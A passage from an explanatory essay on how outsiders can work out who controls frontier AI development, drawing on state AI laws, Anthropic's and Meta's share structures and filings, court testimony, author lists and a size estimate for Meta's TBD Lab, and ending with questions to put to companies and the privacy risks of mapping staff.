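Congress could also override the state laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law where the two conflict. Days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI, according to the law firm Jones Walker. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. But if Congress replaced the state laws with a weaker national rule, the quarterly summaries and California's special protection for whistleblowers could disappear. The European duties would remain, but they would reveal little about a model that an American company never offered in Europe.

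SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal agency. A company that trained a model for the government under a strict enough secrecy clause might therefore be able to withhold its internal risk summaries from California, even without any action by Congress.

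## How an outsider can work out who controls the work

None of these laws makes a company publish who controls its models, so outsiders have to work it out from whatever is already public. Control is easier to trace if one divides it into five questions, because a different person may hold each power:

- Who decides what to train?
- Who allots the computing power?
- Who can use the strongest internal model?
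- Who can stop a training run or a release?
- Who can dismiss the people who do these things?

A list of a team's members gives a reporter people to interview, but it doesn't show who controls the work or is responsible for it. Suppose a reporter gets the names of all twelve people in Harbour, the imaginary team. They may be carrying out a plan that the head of research wrote. An infrastructure manager outside the team can end the project by giving its chips to someone else, and the chief executive can stop the release without being a member. Programmers elsewhere in the company may use the model every day, while the Harbour member who cleans the training data may never need to.

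### Anthropic's share classes

A company that sells shares to the American public must describe its owners, directors and risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue over false statements, so the facts in these filings are usually reliable. The filings are most useful for working out who can dismiss whom.

Anthropic calls its governance "novel" in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed days before its shares began trading. Two bodies choose its directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly own a company, Founder LLC, that holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public shareholders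 would therefore lose even if they all voted against the founders. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares.

Lichtenberg (2026) describes limits on the founders' power in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If most of them cannot agree, the special share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will make replacing them slower.

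All of this is several steps away from a training run. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the chain of control. The trust and the founders elect directors, who supervise the executives, who decide with their staff how to build and deploy Claude. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a training run, they would have to persuade the directors to order a halt, or replace the directors they had elected with people who would. This gives them real power, but the run could easily finish before they managed to stop it.

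The trust's majority can also be weaker than it sounds. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the board in early October, before the share sale. The trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of the four was vacant. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, Daniela Amodei, the president, and a director elected by investors. Because the chief executive could break a tie, the trust's three directors could not have outvoted him without another director's vote. Nothing suggests that the board ever split this way, but someone who knew only that the trust elected a majority would have assumed that its directors could outvote him.

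People disagree about how much the trust matters in the long run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as leaving the founders largely in charge indefinitely, because they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of stock, which votes only on limited matters. On this reading, the trust becomes the main power only after enough founders leave.

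Filings also show an outsider whom to ask. KSL reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules don't require Anthropic's committee for nominating directors to be independent, and the company used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on it. This matters for judging the board's independence, and an outsider would probably never have learned it from an interview.

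Filings are less helpful on computing power. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on it, but that total does not show who divides the chips among teams or how many go to safety research. METR had started to check the latter at Anthropic before the company dropped the exercise.

### Zuckerberg's votes

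An outsider can trace control of Meta to Mark Zuckerberg through its shares. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten, as investors explain in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists about 2,196 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares in April. Class B therefore made up 13.5% of the shares but 60.9% of the votes (3,424 million of 5,620 million). Zuckerberg holds nearly all the Class B shares, and Rijo (2026) puts his share of the vote at 60.6% in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*.

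In October 2026 he used those votes to change the company's charter. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) notified shareholders that holding companies with 56.1% of the votes, all named after his family or his philanthropy, had approved a new class of non-voting stock by written consent. A committee of directors whom Meta describes as independent had unanimously recommended the change. Meta did not need the other shareholders' approval, so it held no shareholder meeting and did not ask them to vote.

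From January 2027 every Meta shareholder will get one non-voting share for each share they own, so Zuckerberg could sell stock without losing control. *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (Gioino, 2026) links the plan to a proposed California wealth tax that could cost him $12 billion. An agreement with Meta restricts sales of his new shares, but if he sold them all, he would own about 6.5% of the company and still have over 60% of the votes. Some shareholders have sued to block the plan, arguing that he "has always been fixated with his control" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*).

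Meta's published voting results can mislead readers about what shareholders other than Zuckerberg think. Suppose he opposes a proposal for an independent safety review, but three quarters of the votes he does not control favor it. The proposal gets about 30% of the total vote and appears to have little support. This is why the investors in PRI's database want Meta to report results separately for each class of share.

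Meta's directors could vote to dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then use his shareholder votes to replace them. This makes him almost impossible to dismiss, and everyone else at Meta works for someone he can remove. But an outsider would need other evidence to show that he chooses what TBD Lab trains, because many controlling shareholders leave such decisions to their managers.

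### Remarks, testimony and author lists

Executives tell investors things they would not volunteer to a reporter. In September 2025 Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, told a Goldman Sachs conference that TBD Lab had "a few dozen" researchers and engineers. Singh reports in *Meta's TBD Lab research unit has 'a few dozen' researchers and engineers* that she said the lab was meant to push Meta's models to the frontier within one to two years. The law punishes executives who deceive investors, so she is unlikely to have invented the figure. But she was also promoting the company. She said "we conceive of it as" a small, talented group, which describes an intention and might have remained true in spirit if the lab had grown to a hundred people.

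Court records can be much more revealing, since witnesses testify under oath and lawyers can obtain private messages. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Zico Kolter testified that his safety committee had made two formal requests to delay models. In a 2025 deposition for the same case, Ilya Sutskever, who was a director when the board dismissed Sam Altman, described a 52-page memo about Altman that he had written for the independent directors. He said most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. The board was learning about its chief executive from two of the people under him, which an organisation chart would not have shown.

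Testimony can be out of date by the time it is given. Sutskever testified almost two years after the events, and by then he and Murati had left OpenAI and most of the directors had changed. Lawyers also ask about whatever helps their client, and neither side in that case had much reason to establish who allocated the chips.

Some author lists on model reports are far more useful than others. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 credited people by job, naming an infrastructure lead, an uptime and stability lead, and Jakub Pachocki as overall lead of the main training stage. A careful outsider could have identified him from it the year before he became chief scientist. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000 authors, and the initials of the first few dozen spell out a sentence about the model, so readers can't infer anything from their order. Meta's safety reports on its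 Muse models credit teams, which protects individuals. Those credits show which department did the testing, but not who could overrule it.

Staff profiles and job advertisements are easy to find but can be misleading. Meta Superintelligence Labs has about 3,000 staff, so a profile that names it as an employer doesn't show which team someone works in. When two researchers left, Meta denied that they had ever been in the core of TBD Lab. The lack of a profile is also weak evidence, because Safe Superintelligence reportedly discourages its staff from mentioning the company. Job advertisements are better evidence of which roles a company needs to fill, but they go out of date. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to run its work on catastrophic risks, and by August 2026 it had split up the team.

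Layoff notices are another public source. California employers must warn the state before large job cuts, and R&D World used such a notice to report that at least 318 of Meta's October 2025 cuts were at its Menlo Park headquarters. Job counts and locations do not show whether the people laid off had been checking anyone's work.

Journalists sometimes build the organization chart that a company will not publish. The Information's chart of Meta Superintelligence Labs shows more than 60 leaders and researchers, nearly 30 of whom reported directly to Alexandr Wang. A manager with 30 direct reports cannot supervise any of them closely, so either they had a great deal of freedom or someone without a manager's title was coordinating them. But the chart covers only about 2% of the division, and the reporters chose whom to include. They last updated it in January 2026, so it cannot include Luke Metz,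 who reportedly joined that August.

### TBD Lab as it looked in September 2025

Several of these sources together give a fair estimate of the size of a team whose members Meta reportedly left off its chart. Li's "a few dozen" probably means 36 to 60 people. If the team had been larger, Li, as finance chief, would more likely have said "under a hundred". Alex Heath of Sources visited the same month and saw "a couple of dozen researchers" and three senior recruits, or about 27 people. Some members must have been in meetings or at home, so the team probably had at least 30.

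A lab size of 30 to 60 people fits both accounts, and 45 is a reasonable middle guess. Li and Heath are independent of each other, so their accounts are stronger evidence than two newspapers repeating one leak. Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* reports that Meta had hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers from other companies by mid-August. That number could be above or below the lab's size, because some of those hires went to other teams or left, and the lab may have taken in existing employees. The 30 to 60 range has about an 80% chance of being right. It could be wrong if Li left out support staff or counted people who had accepted a job but not started.

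The lab's share of the division depends on the date of the division's headcount. R&D World put Superintelligence Labs at just under 3,000 people after the October cuts. Adding back the roughly 600 lost jobs gives about 3,600 in September, since a hiring freeze in between makes other large changes unlikely. The lab was therefore 0.8% to 1.7% of the division in September. Using the later headcount would give 1% to 2%, making the lab's share look a fifth bigger only because the division had shrunk. Meta as a whole had 76,000 employees, according to Fortune's *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more* (2025), so between one in 2,500 and one in 1,300 of them worked in the lab.

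The same sources support some rough answers about control that month:

| Question | Best answer for September 2025 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided what to train? | Wang, unless Zuckerberg overruled him | About 85% |
| Who allotted computing power? | Zuckerberg set the lab's overall priority | About 70% |
| Who could use the strongest internal model? | The lab's members and some staff outside it | About 60% |
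| Who could stop a run or release? | Zuckerberg, and probably Wang | 95% for Zuckerberg, 80% for Wang |
| Who could dismiss these people? | Zuckerberg could dismiss Wang, and Wang the members | 95% for the first, 75% for the second |

Wang ran the lab, but Zuckerberg was closely involved. A Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima reports that the reorganisation dissolved AGI Foundations, the team behind the latest Llama models, and that Zuckerberg approached outside researchers himself, with some offers reaching $100 million. So he probably also had a say in what the lab built, though he may have left most technical choices to the small group he had picked.

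Zuckerberg said he aimed to give each researcher more computing power than any rival did, which supports the view that he set the lab's priority. It does not show who decided when two researchers in the lab wanted the same chips, or whether the infrastructure team could refuse a request.

An outsider can do little more than guess who had access to what the lab was training. The lab's members could presumably use it, though perhaps not every version, and the infrastructure staff who kept the training running may have been able to as well. No public source establishes how many people had access, or whether any safety reviewer did.

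The hiring freeze is the best clue about who could dismiss people. Built In, citing the Journal, reported that nobody could join the division from outside or transfer into it without Wang's personal approval. Someone with that much control over hiring usually has a good deal of say over dismissals too, and Wang wrote the October memo announcing the division's cuts. It is less clear whether he could have dismissed one of Zuckerberg's personal recruits without asking Zuckerberg first.

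An outsider could therefore be fairly sure about the top of the hierarchy but know almost nothing about access, even if they had found all 45 names. Access is the most important factor in the risk that a small group gets a private head start.

### What to ask the company

When the public sources run out, the remaining option is to ask. A journalist, investor or legislator will get further by asking about particular events and roles than about principles:

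- Which role gave final approval for the last large training run, and when?
- Which role can move a tenth of the research chips from one project to another without anyone else's agreement?
- On a given date, how many employees could use the strongest internal model, how senior were they, and who approved their access?
- Which roles can stop a training run or a release, who can overrule them, and when did one of them last do it?
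- Who can dismiss the head of safety, and whose agreement would they need?
- Does anyone outside the management have a complete list of model projects?

Kolter's testimony is a good example of an answer about stopping a release, because it was specific but revealed nothing that would help a rival train a model.

Evasive answers tend to be true but uninformative. "We limit access to staff who need it" would be accurate whether 12 people had access or 3,000. "Safety is everyone's responsibility" doesn't identify anyone who could lose their job over it. A company asked when someone last stopped a release may describe its procedure for stopping one, and a company asked about internal models may describe the ones it sells. The wording of a question can also make evasion easy. Senator Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had rejected any of its safety committee's recommendations, but it is better to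 ask first what the committee recommended.

A company may have a good reason for refusing to answer. The date of a training run, for example, might help a competitor guess when the next model will appear. If the company gives that reason and adds that its board's safety committee has the date, the outsider at least knows who can check. A refusal that gives no reason and offers no other way to check is much worse, particularly when the question is as harmless as how many people have access.

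Putting the same question to more than one person helps. If the company says that its safety staff can stop a training run, an evaluator who has worked there may know whether those staff believe it. Asking again six months later also helps, because a quiet change of wording from "approves" to "advises" can mean that someone has lost authority.

### How a map can mislead or do harm

Information about AI companies goes out of date fast. In late October Mowshowitz put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, and within a week the amended filing gave a total almost $100 billion higher. Reporting lines can change as quickly, but companies have no duty to announce most of those changes. Each entry in a map of who reports to whom should therefore carry the date of its evidence, which may be much earlier than its publication date.

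Job titles can also mislead. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) describes Dina Powell McCormick as co-lead of Meta Compute. That title doesn't show whether she allots chips to researchers, because "compute" could mean raising money for data centres, building them or dividing up their capacity, and a co-lead might handle only one of these. The title is a reason to ask her or Meta which decisions she makes. Conversely, a senior researcher with no managerial title may settle most arguments about a training run because colleagues trust their judgement.

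The most serious risk is to the people on the map. Each fact may be harmless by itself, but someone who combines an author list, a few profiles and a conference programme could identify the five people who understand a new training method. Recruiters and spies would pay for that list. The Information already lets its paying subscribers download its chart as a spreadsheet, so another map would reveal little more about the best-known researchers, but it could still harm less prominent ones.

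For most purposes an outsider does not need employees' names. A statement such as "The head of research approved the run, and two reviewers outside the team had access" is enough to judge whether anyone independent was involved. Directors and senior executives should be named, because their names are public anyway and they ought to answer personally for their decisions. If a junior employee's identity matters, for example because a reviewer is married to the person whose work they review, the company can give the name to a regulator or an evaluator in confidence.
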